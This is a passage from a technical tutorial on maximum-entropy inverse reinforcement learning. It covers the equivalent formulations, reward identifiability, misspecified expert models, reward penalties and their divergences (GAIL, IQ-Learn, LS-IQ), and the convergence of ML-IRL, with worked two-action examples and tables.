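The comparison reverses if the expert always takes the first action. The ordinary loop stops at any positive θ, because the learner already matches the expert. In the soft loop, the update is 1 − p, where p is the learner's probability of taking the first action. This update is always positive, so θ grows towards infinity unless something bounds or penalises the reward.

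The temperature α also has to be large enough for the step size. The soft solution is θ = α ln 4, and near it p changes with θ at a rate of 0.16/α. If each round adds η(0.8 − p) to θ, the updates converge only when η is below 12.5α. At α = 0.01 this limit is 0.125, so with a step size of 0.2 the soft loop oscillates much as the ordinary one does.

### Three formulations

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey reached the same update in 2010 without starting from likelihood. They looked for the policy with the highest causal entropy H(π) among those whose expected features μ(π) equal the expert's:

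maximise H(π) subject to μ(π) = μ(expert).

The idea is to reproduce the features and otherwise commit to as little as possible. The standard way to solve such a problem is to drop the constraint and charge for violating it, with a price θᵢ for each feature:

H(π) + θ · ( μ(π) − μ(expert) ).

For fixed Lagrange multipliers, the policy that maximises this expression is the soft-optimal policy for the reward θ · φ(s, a) at α = 1. The reward weights θ are thus the multipliers of the matching constraints. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that minimise this maximum. The gradient of the dual objective is μ(π_θ) − μ(expert), so gradient descent on it is the same as gradient ascent on the likelihood.

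A game gives a third route. One player picks a reward r and the other picks a policy π:

min over r, max over π: E_π[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] + α H(π) − E_expert[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The policy player's best reply is the soft-optimal policy. With that policy, the expression equals the soft value of the starting states minus the expert's return. This is −αL(θ), the negative of the quantity from the likelihood derivation. The reward player seeks the reward that minimizes this difference. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that maximum causal entropy IRL and generative adversarial imitation learning are both based on this game.

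In the two-action example, constrained entropy maximisation, its dual and maximum likelihood all give the same answer. The only policy that satisfies the matching constraint has p = 0.8, and its entropy is 0.500. The dual problem minimises log(1 + exp(θ)) − 0.8θ, which has a minimum of 0.500 at θ = ln 4. The maximum log-likelihood is −0.500, at the same θ.

Zeng and colleagues prove this duality for infinite-horizon discounted problems when the reward is linear in its features. The likelihood is then concave in θ, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum. A neural-network reward has no fixed list of features to match, and the maximum-entropy justification no longer applies. The gradient formula still holds, but the objective can have several local optima in the network's weights. Gleave and Toyer report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

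### When the demonstrations include luck

The likelihood derivation cancelled the expected value of the next state against the value of the state the expert actually reached. That is correct on average. In a finite set of demonstrations, though, some experts were luckier than others. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write down the leftover term exactly, for episodes of fixed length without discounting. For every trajectory,

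−α Σ log π_r(aₜ | sₜ) = (best soft value − return of the trajectory) + Σ luckₜ,

where luckₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(s′) | sₜ, aₜ], and the draw of the first state counts as luck as well. The left side is the likelihood loss and the bracket is the min-max loss.

Luck averages to zero over the true dynamics, so the two losses have the same minimisers in expectation. If transitions and the starting state are deterministic, luck is zero on every trajectory and the equivalence holds for any finite dataset. With random transitions, the two problems differ. The min-max loss is always convex in the reward because it is a maximum of linear functions, but the likelihood loss generally isn't convex.

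The proof of non-convexity uses a two-step example with states x and y, starting in x. Action a leads to y with certainty, while action b leads to x or y with equal probability. At the second step, action a gives a reward of θx in state x and θy in state y, and action b gives no reward. The dataset is a single demonstration in which the expert took action b, reached y and then took action a. The likelihood losses below are from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and the other two columns follow from their formula at α = 1.

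| θx | θy | Min-max loss | Luck | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| −4 | 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The middle row is exactly halfway between the other two. Its likelihood loss is higher than theirs, so an optimiser that starts on one side of this ridge may never reach the other. Its min-max loss is lower than theirs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that efficient methods exist for the min-max problem, but that it is unclear whether the likelihood problem can be solved efficiently under random transitions.

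Common algorithms update the reward using the average over the demonstrations minus the average over the learner's trajectories. This difference is the negative gradient of the min-max loss on the available data. An algorithm that follows it on a fixed set of demonstrations from a random environment is therefore solving the min-max problem, even if its designers derived the update from likelihood.

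A convex loss may have no minimum. In the example, every demonstration takes b and then reaches y, but b leads to y only half the time, so no policy can match the demonstrated visits. If every reward entry is free to vary, the reward player can use this mismatch to lower the loss without limit, which is one reason to restrict the reward.

The theorem also covers the case where the candidate rewards are the scaled log-probabilities, α log π(a | s), of any set of policies. Under such a reward every soft value is zero, so there is no luck term even when transitions are random. Min-max IRL over these rewards is then the same problem as behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood over the original policies, so the inner loop adds nothing. The inner loop can improve on cloning only if the reward class rules out some policies that cloning would allow, for example because the class has too few features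 to explain them.

### What the demonstrations leave open

Cao and colleagues describe exactly which rewards survive a perfect fit. Take any policy π that gives every action positive probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

is the only reward for which π is soft-optimal and v is the soft value function. Since v is arbitrary, the policy determines the reward only up to potential-based shaping. Setting v to zero everywhere recovers the "copied action" reward, α log π.

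The update cannot distinguish among these rewards. A shaping term adds the same total to the expert's return and the learner's, so it contributes nothing to the expected gradient. If the reward is a table, gradient steps never change it along the shaping directions, and its components there keep their initial values. For rewards linear in features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the directions the data cannot determine are those in which the min-max loss is flat, and that these directions are the same at every θ.

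The ambiguity of scale from the two-action example also appears in the formula, since doubling α and v doubles r and leaves π unchanged.

Entropy regularisation does not remove the ambiguity in IRL, though it is sometimes presented as doing so. It makes the policy unique for a given reward, but different rewards can still produce the same policy. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* and use a least-squares criterion to select one of the compatible rewards. This gives an estimator a well-defined target, but the choice is a convention, and the expert's true reward may be a different one.

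Extra information has to come from behaviour under changed conditions. Cao and colleagues consider two soft-optimal experts that share a reward but face different dynamics or discount factors. Equating the two expressions for r gives one linear equation per state-action pair. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 equations for 200 unknown values, which is usually enough to fix the reward up to a constant once α is known. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this. If the two environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

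A reward learned in one environment can therefore fail in a very similar one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the dynamics differ at all, even in one state, some reward that fits the expert perfectly is as wrong as possible in the new environment. They allow rewards that depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability, and add M to the reward for reaching A and −M to the reward for reaching B. The expected reward is unchanged, so no demonstration can reveal the addition. If the probabilities shift to 51% for A and 49% for B, the action's expected reward changes by 0.02M, and M can be any number. The paper proves a corresponding result for a changed discount factor. These are worst cases over all rewards compatible with the expert's behavior, and restricting the reward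 class can exclude many of them.

### Experts who are not soft-optimal

So far we have assumed that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model. But people do not choose actions by computing soft Q-values. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate argue that human behaviour is far more complex than any of the standard models, so real data may lead to systematic errors.

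In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate count a departure from the model as harmless if the inferred reward still ranks all policies as the true reward does. By this standard, the only error the soft-optimal model tolerates is a wrong temperature, which just rescales the reward. None of the standard models tolerates assuming the wrong dynamics or the wrong discount factor.

The inferred rewards can rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose action A ends the episode with reward 0, while action B gives reward 1 and leads to a state with four further actions, each with reward 0. If the expert is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its ordinary Q-value, it takes B 73 per cent of the time and then picks evenly among the four. A soft-optimal agent at α = 1 would value the extra choice after B at log 4 = 1.39. To match the expert's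 73 per cent, an IRL method based on that model must assign B a reward 0.39 lower than A's, even though B's true reward is 1 higher.

Some models of the expert are more robust to misspecification when the learned reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that, under this criterion, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to any expert who tries every action and takes the best ones most often. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any deviation from that assumption. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), places the soft-optimal model somewhere between the two.

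How much this matters depends on what the reward is used for. In the example, the soft-optimal policy for the mistaken reward still takes B 73 per cent of the time, so the imitation is perfect. Such a match is possible because, by Cao and colleagues' formula, any policy that uses every action is soft-optimal for some reward. With a restricted reward class a perfect match may be impossible, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the min-max problem then amounts to finding, among the policies that are soft-optimal for rewards in the class, the one whose trajectory distribution is closest to the expert's in KL divergence. Their guarantees do not require a soft-optimal expert. The objection is much more serious for anyone who wants to infer preferences from the reward or optimise it elsewhere, and Skalse and Abate say they wrote mainly with that use in mind.

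One reply is to model people better. Skalse and Abate cite IRL methods for experts who discount hyperbolically, and so overweight the near future, and for experts who are sensitive to risk. In experiments with several models from behavioural psychology, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a more accurate one reduces them. Learning the behaviour model from data is harder. Shah and colleagues (2019) ran into significant practical problems when they tried it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a learner that infers the reward and the behaviour model together, and prefers pairs that are jointly simple, always has degenerate solutions available.

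A more modest fix is to change the policy's regulariser. In the example with A and B, a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy removes the bonus for having four actions, and the inferred difference becomes 1, the correct value. Other penalties change how the model treats rare actions. In the two-action problem, replacing the entropy with ½(1 − Σ π(a | s)²) gives p = ½ + θ/(2α), cut off at 0 and 1. The min-max update is still 0.8 − p, because the argument about small changes near a maximum holds for any penalty that makes the best policy unique. At α = 1, the inferred θ for the same expert is 0.6 instead of 1.39. If the expert always takes the first action, the inferred reward is finite, because p reaches 1 at θ = 1 and the update stops.

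Each regulariser is still an assumption about how the expert departs from the best action, and demonstrations from a single environment may fit several of them equally well. Skalse and Abate expect many other continuous behaviour models to be like the soft-optimal model, which tolerates errors of scale but little else.

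## Restricting and penalising the reward function

A soft inner loop doesn't by itself keep the reward finite. If the expert always takes the first of two actions, the outer loop keeps raising θ. If the demonstrations contain lucky outcomes that no policy can reproduce, the outer loop can lower its loss without bound. Practical methods therefore usually limit the reward function as well. The form of the limit determines how closely the learner has to match the expert, and in what respects.

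### Class, penalty and entropy

Researchers use the word "regularisation" for several different devices. A reward class restricts the outer loop to certain rewards, such as weighted sums of chosen features, rewards between −B and B, rewards that ignore the action, or Lipschitz rewards, which change by at most K per unit of distance between state-action pairs. A reward penalty ψ(r) allows every reward but penalises some more than others, usually the large ones. The entropy term αH(π) affects the policy that the inner loop computes for a given reward, but doesn't itself involve the reward function.

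```
repeat
    π ← policy that maximises
          E_π[return under r] + α·H(π)               # INNER LOOP: entropy
    r ← reward in the class that minimises
          learner's return − expert's return + ψ(r)  # OUTER LOOP: class and penalty
```

Swamy and colleagues write maximum-entropy IRL in this form, except that their reward step compares the expert with the average of all the learner's policies so far. For a given r, the inner loop returns the same soft-optimal policy whether or not the outer loop has a penalty.

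Entropy and limits on the reward are easy to confuse because either can make the learner more random than the expert. But entropy does this only if the reward is also limited. In the two-action example, the expert takes the first action 80 per cent of the time. If θ has no limit, the learner still matches the expert when α rises from 1 to 2, because the outer loop raises θ from 1.39 to 2.77. If the reward class caps θ at 1, the learner takes the first action 73 per cent of the time at α = 1 and 62 per cent at α = 2.

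### From a penalty on rewards to a measure of mismatch

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out which policy results from running IRL with a penalty ψ to completion and then running maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on the reward it finds. Their answer uses the convex conjugate of ψ, which is

ψ*(x) = max over r of [ Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a) − ψ(r) ].

Let x be the expert's occupancy minus the learner's, d_E − d_π. Then Σ x · r is the amount by which the expert out-earns the learner under r, and ψ*(x) is the largest such lead that any reward can produce after paying its penalty. (If the lead has no largest value, ψ* is infinite.)

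Adding ψ to the game from the previous section gives

min over r, max over π: Σ d_π · r − Σ d_E · r + αH(π) + ψ(r).

The proof first replaces policies with occupancy measures. A non-negative table d is a valid occupancy measure if the visits to each state equal the starts in that state plus γ times the transitions into it. These equations are linear, so the average of two valid tables is also valid. Each valid table belongs to exactly one policy, which takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′).

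In terms of d, the return is linear and the entropy is strictly concave. If ψ is convex, the minimax theorem allows the two players to move in either order. With the policy fixed first, the reward player's problem is to minimise ψ(r) − Σ (d_E − d_π) · r, and the minimum is −ψ*(d_E − d_π) by definition. This leaves the policy player to maximise αH(π) − ψ*(d_E − d_π). In other words:

**IRL with penalty ψ, followed by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, gives the policy that minimises ψ*(d_E − d_π) − αH(π).**

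The last step of the proof relies on the entropy term, which ensures that the recovered reward has only one optimal policy. Reinforcement learning on that reward must therefore return the policy from the game's solution. Without the entropy term in the inner loop, several policies could be optimal for the final reward, as happened when θ settled at zero in the two-action example.

Ho and Ermon write the result as ψ*(d_π − d_E), with the occupancies in the opposite order, because they work with costs, c = −r. Penalising c is the same as penalising −r, and the two minus signs cancel, so both versions describe the same quantity. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) uses the reward version. The order makes no difference when ψ(r) = ψ(−r), but it does for the GAIL penalty below.

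The derivation requires a convex set of rewards. The rewards a neural network can represent generally don't form a convex set, so the result is an idealisation when the reward is a network.

### The two-action example with a penalty

Put the penalty (λ/2)θ² on the payoff of the first action, with α = 1. The mismatch is x = 0.8 − p, and the conjugate is x²/(2λ), which the reward θ = x/λ attains. The theorem says that the learner minimises

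(0.8 − p)² / (2λ) − H(p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives log(p / (1 − p)) = (0.8 − p)/λ. The penalised outer loop gives the same equation directly. It stops when the update 0.8 − p equals the slope of the penalty, λθ, and the soft-optimal policy has θ = log(p / (1 − p)). At λ = 0.1 the solution is θ ≈ 0.90 and p ≈ 0.71.

The penalty λ × |θ| has slope λ for any positive θ, so the outer loop stops once the learner is within 0.1 of the expert, at p = 0.70 and θ = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The table adds two other experts and a cap on θ. Each cell gives θ, with p in brackets.

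| Expert takes first action | No limit | (λ/2)θ², λ = 0.1 | λ × absolute value of θ, λ = 0.1 | θ between −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 (0.55) | 0.14 (0.54) | 0 (0.50) | 0.20 (0.55) |
| 80% | 1.39 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.71) | 0.85 (0.70) | 1.39 (0.80) |
| 100% | diverges | 1.63 (0.84) | 2.20 (0.90) | 2.00 (0.88) |

All three limits keep θ finite for the expert who always takes the first action. The squared penalty shrinks every reward somewhat. The absolute-value penalty sets the reward for a weak preference to exactly zero. For example, it does this for an expert who takes the first action 55 per cent of the time, because a coin flip already matches that frequency to within 0.1. With many features, this penalty therefore produces rewards that use only a few of them. The cap has no effect until θ reaches it, so it does not distort the 80 per cent expert's reward.

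A tolerance of 0.1 can be reasonable when there are few demonstrations. If the 80 per cent figure comes from 12 choices out of 15, its standard error is about 0.10, so a learner that matches it exactly is partly fitting noise.

### Which penalty gives which measure

The same calculation works for other classes and penalties. Restricting rewards to a class is equivalent to using a penalty that is zero for rewards in the class and infinite for all others. In the table, the occupancies are rescaled to sum to one, and E_E and E_π denote averages over the expert's and the learner's state-action pairs. For rewards of the form r = w · φ, the gaps are the expert's average features minus the learner's.

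| Limit on the reward | Mismatch that the learner minimises, less α times entropy |
|---|---|
| None | zero if the occupancies match exactly, otherwise infinite |
| ℓ1 penalty: λ times the sum of absolute weights | zero if every gap is at most λ in size, otherwise infinite |
| Squared penalty: (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights | sum of squared gaps, divided by 2λ |
| ℓ1 ball: absolute weights sum to at most B | B times the largest gap |
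| ℓ2 ball: weight vector has length at most B | B times the length of the vector of gaps |
| Rewards between −B and B | 2B times the total variation distance |
| Lipschitz rewards with constant K | K times the Wasserstein-1 distance |
| GAIL penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to a constant |
| λ E_E[r²] | χ² divergence of learner from expert, divided by 4λ |
| λ ( ½E_E[r²] + ½E_π[r²] ) | χ² divergence of expert from the mixture, divided by λ |

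The first row shows why an unrestricted reward class works badly on real data. In a large environment, a few demonstrations cover a tiny share of the state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon point out that under exact matching, the learner could never visit the others, merely because the dataset is small.

An ℓ1 penalty relaxes this, but λ has to be large enough. In the two-step example from the previous section, every demonstration takes action b and reaches state y, although b leads to y only half the time. A learner that takes b with probability q falls short of the demonstrated frequency of b by 1 − q and of the demonstrated visits to y by at least q/2, so the larger gap is at least 1/3. If every reward entry is free and λ is below 1/3, the loss still has no minimum. A squared penalty on every entry, or a bound on every entry, always gives a finite loss.

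Abbeel and Ng's original feature matching corresponds to the ℓ2 ball, and Renard and colleagues use the ℓ1 ball with B = 1. The ℓ1 ball puts the whole reward on the feature the learner currently matches worst.

Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. Wasserstein-1 is the average distance one would have to move visits to turn one distribution into the other. The difference matters when expert and learner have no states in common. Suppose the learner drives exactly as the expert does, but half a metre further left. If the offset shrank to a centimetre, total variation would stay at its maximum, while the Wasserstein distance would fall from 0.5 to 0.01. Garg and colleagues use a gradient penalty to enforce the Lipschitz constraint. A squared penalty is no substitute because, as Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*,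 it controls the size of the reward but need not make the reward smooth.

The choice of divergence may matter less in practice than the table suggests. In a small test on a simulated lunar lander with a single demonstration, Garg and colleagues found similar results for the Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and χ² divergences, and worse results for the KL divergence.

### GAIL

Ho and Ermon designed their own penalty to combine the flexibility of an unrestricted class with a mismatch that stays finite. The resulting method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In terms of rewards, the penalty is infinite unless r is positive everywhere, and otherwise it is

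ψ(r) = E_E[ r − log(1 − exp(−r)) ].

In the conjugate, the first r cancels the expert's return, leaving the maximum over positive rewards of E_E[log(1 − exp(−r))] − E_π[r]. Substituting D = exp(−r), which lies between 0 and 1, gives

ψ*(d_E − d_π) = max over D of E_E[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] + E_π[ log D(s, a) ].

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier that receives state-action pairs from both sources and assigns probability D to the learner having produced them. The inverse reinforcement learning problem has become a classification problem. The best classifier is D = d_π / (d_π + d_E), so the reward is

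r = −log D = log(1 + d_E/d_π).

Substituting the best classifier D into the objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus log 4. Ho and Ermon define this divergence as the sum of the KL divergences from each distribution to their average. It is zero only when the expert and learner distributions match, so GAIL can in principle reproduce any expert exactly, unlike methods limited to a narrow linear class of rewards. In practice, GAIL trains a neural network as the classifier and alternates small updates to the classifier and the policy.

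The formula for r is a problem for anyone who wants the reward itself. When the learner matches the expert exactly, D is ½ everywhere and the reward is log 2 for every action. In the two-action example with the 80 per cent expert, the GAIL penalty at α = 1 gives a learner that takes the first action only 61 per cent of the time, and the two rewards differ by 0.43. At α = 0.1 the learner takes it 76 per cent of the time, and the rewards differ by 0.115. Dividing the difference by α gives 0.43 and 1.15, which approaches the unpenalised value of 1.39 as α falls, so the preference can still be recovered in principle. But the difference itself shrinks to zero, and small errors in the classifier can easily obscure it.

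Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight to zero on every task except Reacher, a simulated arm. With four demonstrations on Reacher, a weight of 0.001 improved the average score from −67 to −32, though behaviour cloning did better, at −11. On the other tasks, the entropy-free objective is optimal when the learner matches the expert exactly, and the reward is then constant. This is fine for imitation, which was their aim, but one can learn little from the final classifier about what the expert wanted.

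### Squared penalties and LS-IQ

Garg and colleagues suggest a squared penalty over the expert's data, λE_E[r²]. The best reward for each pair maximises (d_E − d_π)r − λd_E r², which gives

r = (1 − d_π/d_E) / (2λ).

This reward never exceeds 1/(2λ), but it has no lower limit. It becomes very negative for pairs that the learner visits often and the expert almost never does, and in a finite dataset most pairs have no expert visits. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) reports that this penalty made training unstable with continuous actions. The published IQ-Learn code already averaged r² over both expert and learner data, and *LS-IQ* explains why this worked much better.

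With the penalty λ(½E_E[r²] + ½E_π[r²]), the best reward maximises (d_E − d_π)r − (λ/2)(d_E + d_π)r², and the solution is

r = (1/λ) · (d_E − d_π) / (d_E + d_π).

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the reward lies between −1/λ and 1/λ. The mismatch becomes a χ² divergence between the expert's distribution and an equal mixture of expert and learner. This divergence is at most 1 because the mixture's density is at least half the expert's everywhere. The next table compares the rewards under the two squared penalties and under GAIL. It uses λ = ½ for the expert-only penalty and λ = 1 for the mixture penalty, so that both penalise rewards on expert data equally.

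| Share of expert's visits | Share of learner's visits | Expert-only squared penalty | Mixture squared penalty | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | −49 | −0.96 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 | 3.93 |

Completing the square gives another view of the mixture penalty. Up to a constant, the reward step minimises

(λ/2) ( E_E[ (r − 1/λ)² ] + E_π[ (r + 1/λ)² ] ).

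This is ordinary least-squares regression, with a target of 1/λ on expert data and −1/λ on learner data. Where both agents go, the fitted value is a weighted average of the two targets. The known targets also limit the range of Q. Without the entropy bonus, Q must lie between −1/(λ(1 − γ)) and 1/(λ(1 − γ)), or between −100 and 100 for λ = 1 and γ = 0.99. Al-Hafez and colleagues clip the critic's training targets to this range. On expert data, they replace the usual target with the maximum value. They justify this replacement only by intuition and acknowledge that it introduces a bias, but fixing the targets significantly improved performance in their ablations.

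The mixture penalty breaks the clean division between the loops. Half of it is an average over the learner's own visits, so the policy can change how large the penalty is. Zhou and colleagues write out the reward that the inner loop should then maximise. For an equal mixture, it is

r + (λ/2) r².

At λ = 1, rewards of −1, 0 and 1 become −0.5, 0 and 1.5. The order stays the same over the allowed range, but differences among bad actions shrink and differences among good ones grow. The IQ-Learn code ignored this term. Al-Hafez and colleagues trained an extra critic to account for it and found that this made little difference, so ignoring it seems mostly harmless on the locomotion tasks they tried.

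Limits on the sign of the reward can do more damage, especially if episodes can end. Suppose that every action in the stay-or-leave example, including leaving, earns GAIL's log 2, and that no reward follows the end of an episode. With γ = 0.9, staying forever returns 6.9 and leaving at once returns 0.69, so the reward favours staying whatever the expert did. Negative rewards create the opposite bias, towards ending early. Al-Hafez and colleagues instead treat the end of an episode as a state that continues forever and has its own reward, 1/λ in expert data and −1/λ in learner data. They tested this on a task in which a point must reach a target without entering a zone that ends the episode. IQ-Learn, which gives the end of an episode a value of zero, did not reach the target consistently, while the corrected version solved the task.

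Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, object that fixed targets treat all tasks and all state-action pairs alike. Their method trains one target for expert data and one for learner data, and each moves towards the average reward on its data. If each target reached that average, the penalty on each dataset would equal the variance of the reward within it. When the expert and learner visit entirely different pairs, a reward of M on the expert's pairs and −M on the learner's would then incur no penalty, however large M is. The bound on the reward therefore depends on the targets moving slowly.

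Karimi and Ebadzadeh's method was the only one of four in their experiments to reach expert level on a simulated humanoid with three demonstrations. The plot behind this result shows the top quarter of episode returns over five runs. The method also uses a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns, so the penalty may not be the only reason for the result. In a separate test on the simulated ant that varied only the penalty, versions with an adaptive target on just one side got gradually worse during training and did not consistently reach expert level.

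### Rewards that ignore the action

Restricting the reward to a function of state, r(s), is meant to help it transfer to other environments. Potential-based shaping, which makes rewards ambiguous, adds γE[h(s′)] − h(s) to the reward. This term usually depends on the action, because different actions lead to different next states. A state-only reward class therefore excludes it unless every action in a given state leads to the same expected h(s′).

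In the earlier example of the driver at the fork, the town is to the left, the quarry is to the right, and the true reward is 1 for being in the town. With γ = 1 and α = 1, the data show only that turning left is worth 1 more in total than turning right. If the outer loop uses a very weak squared penalty to pick the smallest reward table that fits, it divides this difference equally among the four entries, with +¼ for turning left and for the town, and −¼ for turning right and for the quarry. If roadworks then swap the roads, turning left is worth ¼ − ¼ = 0 and turning right is worth −¼ + ¼ = 0, so the driver is indifferent. Under a state-only restriction, the smallest reward that fits is +½ for the town and −½ for the quarry, and after the swap the driver correctly prefers turning right by 1.

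Garg and colleagues note that a strongly convex penalty makes the recovered reward unique, but this example shows that the unique reward need not be the right one. The squared penalty produced the smallest table, and half of that table was a copied action.

The conjugate result also shows that if r can be any function of the state, the mismatch is zero whenever expert and learner visit each state equally often. The entropy term then determines the learner's actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) uses a slightly larger class, with rewards on transitions from one state to the next, and proves that the learner then matches how often the expert makes each transition. With either class, a learner can use demonstrations that record only states. Garg and colleagues also derived a version of their method without expert actions and plotted its rewards for a point moving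 on a plane. The rewards were high on all sides of the target and favoured no direction of travel. When actions are missing, LS-IQ instead trains a model to guess them from successive states, and it did about as well on benchmarks as with the real actions.

A reward that depends only on the state cannot represent some preferences. If both actions in the two-action example lead to the same place, a state-only learner takes each action half the time, even if the expert always takes the first. Representing a robot's avoidance of large motor forces, or a driver's dislike of left turns, requires a reward that depends on the action or a state that records it. In an MDP with 100 states and 4 actions, a state-only reward has 100 adjustable numbers and a policy has 300, so most policies have no state-only reward that reproduces them exactly.

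### What a restriction costs

Linear classes have the same problem when the designer leaves out a feature. Suppose the true reward is −(speed − 50)², so the expert always drives at 50 km/h, but the only feature is speed. A learner that drives at 30 half the time and 70 half the time has the same average speed as the expert, so the two get the same average reward under every reward in the class. Under the true reward, the expert averages 0 and the learner −400. Adding the square of speed as a second feature separates them, because it averages 2,500 for the expert and 2,900 for the learner. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that matching the expert's average features means matching its performance holds only for rewards that the features can express.

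Ho and Ermon's experiments suggest how large this cost can be. They compared GAIL with two methods that use linear classes, one with weights in an ℓ2 ball and one with non-negative weights that add up to one. All three had the same policy network and the same amount of environment interaction. These are the average scores with the largest dataset for each task:

| Task | Random policy | Expert | ℓ2 ball | Non-negative weights | GAIL |
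|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 14 | 3,571 | 3,331 | 3,459 | 3,561 |
| HalfCheetah | −282 | 4,463 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 |
| Ant | −70 | 4,228 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 123 | 9,575 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 |

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the linear classes were nearly sufficient. On Ant, both did far worse than random actions at every dataset size. As the number of demonstrations rose from 4 to 25, the ℓ2-ball method's score fell from −2,053 to −5,122, while the other method's improved from −5,744 to −3,271. Extra demonstrations reduce the error in the estimated features but can't add missing features.

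Renard and colleagues formalise this shortfall as the realisability error, which is how far the expert falls below the soft-optimal score under the most favourable reward in the class. For the expert who always chooses the first action, with α = 1 and θ capped at 1, the most favourable reward is θ = 1. The best soft value is then 1.313 and the expert scores 1, so the error is 0.313. Raising the cap to 2 reduces the error to 0.127, and a cap of 4 reduces it to 0.018. Adding features also reduces it. Renard and colleagues' guarantee for the recovered reward includes this error as a fixed term that training cannot remove. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead measure the learner against the best policy that the class can produce, so their error can be small even when the learner imitates the expert poorly, if the class is badly chosen.

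A penalty can distort the recovered reward even when the reward class contains the true one. Suppose an agent faces two separate two-action decisions, with the same true preference of 1.39 in each, but reaches the second in only one episode out of ten. With the penalty (λ/2)θ² on each payoff and λ = 0.1, the first preference is estimated as 0.90 and the second as 0.24, because the second decision provides a tenth as much evidence but has the same penalty coefficient. The first preference therefore appears nearly four times as strong as the second. This has little effect on imitation in the original environment, where the second decision is rare. In an environment where that decision comes up constantly, a learner using the recovered reward gets it wrong far more often than the expert would.

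Penalties that average over visits, such as those of GAIL and LS-IQ, avoid this distortion. Their rewards depend only on the ratio of expert to learner visits, which is the same for a common decision and a rare one. But Al-Hafez and colleagues observe that if neither agent visits a state-action pair, its reward can take any value without affecting the divergence, so a user who applies the reward to new states depends on how the network extrapolates.

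A penalty can also speed up learning, because it adds curvature to the reward player's problem. Zhou and colleagues prove this speed-up for the penalised objective. They caution that the result does not carry over directly to ordinary imitation, where one must also account for the bias that the penalties introduce.

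## How far to optimise the policy before each reward step

A penalty can stabilise the reward updates, but each update still needs a policy to compare with the expert. Solving the policy problem completely every time, as Rust's algorithm does, gives the exact gradient but requires a full reinforcement learning run per update. Most of that computation is redundant, since a small change in the reward usually requires only a small change in the policy. One way to reduce the computation is to take a single policy step per reward step. Another is to limit how far the policy or the reward may move in each round, so that a short optimisation is enough.

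### One policy step per reward step

In ML-IRL (maximum-likelihood IRL), the algorithm of Zeng and colleagues, each round makes one step of soft policy iteration and one step on the reward parameters θ:

```
repeat K times
    Q ← exact soft Q-function of the current policy π under r_θ
    π ← policy proportional to exp(Q)                  # one policy step (α = 1)
    g ← Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ along one expert trajectory
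        − the same sum along one trajectory of π
    θ ← θ + step size · g                              # one reward step
```

The gradient formula calls for trajectories of the soft-optimal policy, and π is only on its way there. The convergence proof therefore has to show that π keeps up. Let e be the largest error in Q, over all state-action pairs, compared with the soft Q-function of the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. A policy step multiplies e by at most γ. The reward step then moves the target. It changes the Q-function of the current policy by at most L times the change in θ, and the optimal Q-function by at most the same amount, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the soft Q-function in the reward parameters. Together,

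e_new ≤ γ · e_old + 2L · ‖θ_new − θ_old‖.

If every reward step has length δ, this bound converges to the solution of e = γe + 2Lδ, which is 2Lδ/(1 − γ), or 200Lδ for γ = 0.99. L is also large, because a change in the reward adds up over all later steps. If the reward's gradient never exceeds 1 in length, Zeng and colleagues' value for L is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the same γ. The policy's log-probabilities can be off by up to twice the error in Q.

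With reward steps of constant length, the error bound never reaches zero, but it shrinks in proportion to δ. Zeng and colleagues make the step size proportional to K^(−σ), where K is the total number of rounds. The average policy error then falls as K^(−σ), apart from a 1/K term for the starting error. Smaller steps also slow the reward's progress, which adds a term of order K^(σ−1) to the average squared gradient. This term balances the K^(−σ) term at σ = ½. Both the policy error and the squared gradient then fall as K^(−1/2), so cutting the squared gradient tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

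For a neural-network reward, a vanishing gradient guarantees only a stationary point. The theorem assumes that the reward is smooth, that every policy's state distribution converges at a geometric rate, and that the exact soft Q-function is available in every round.

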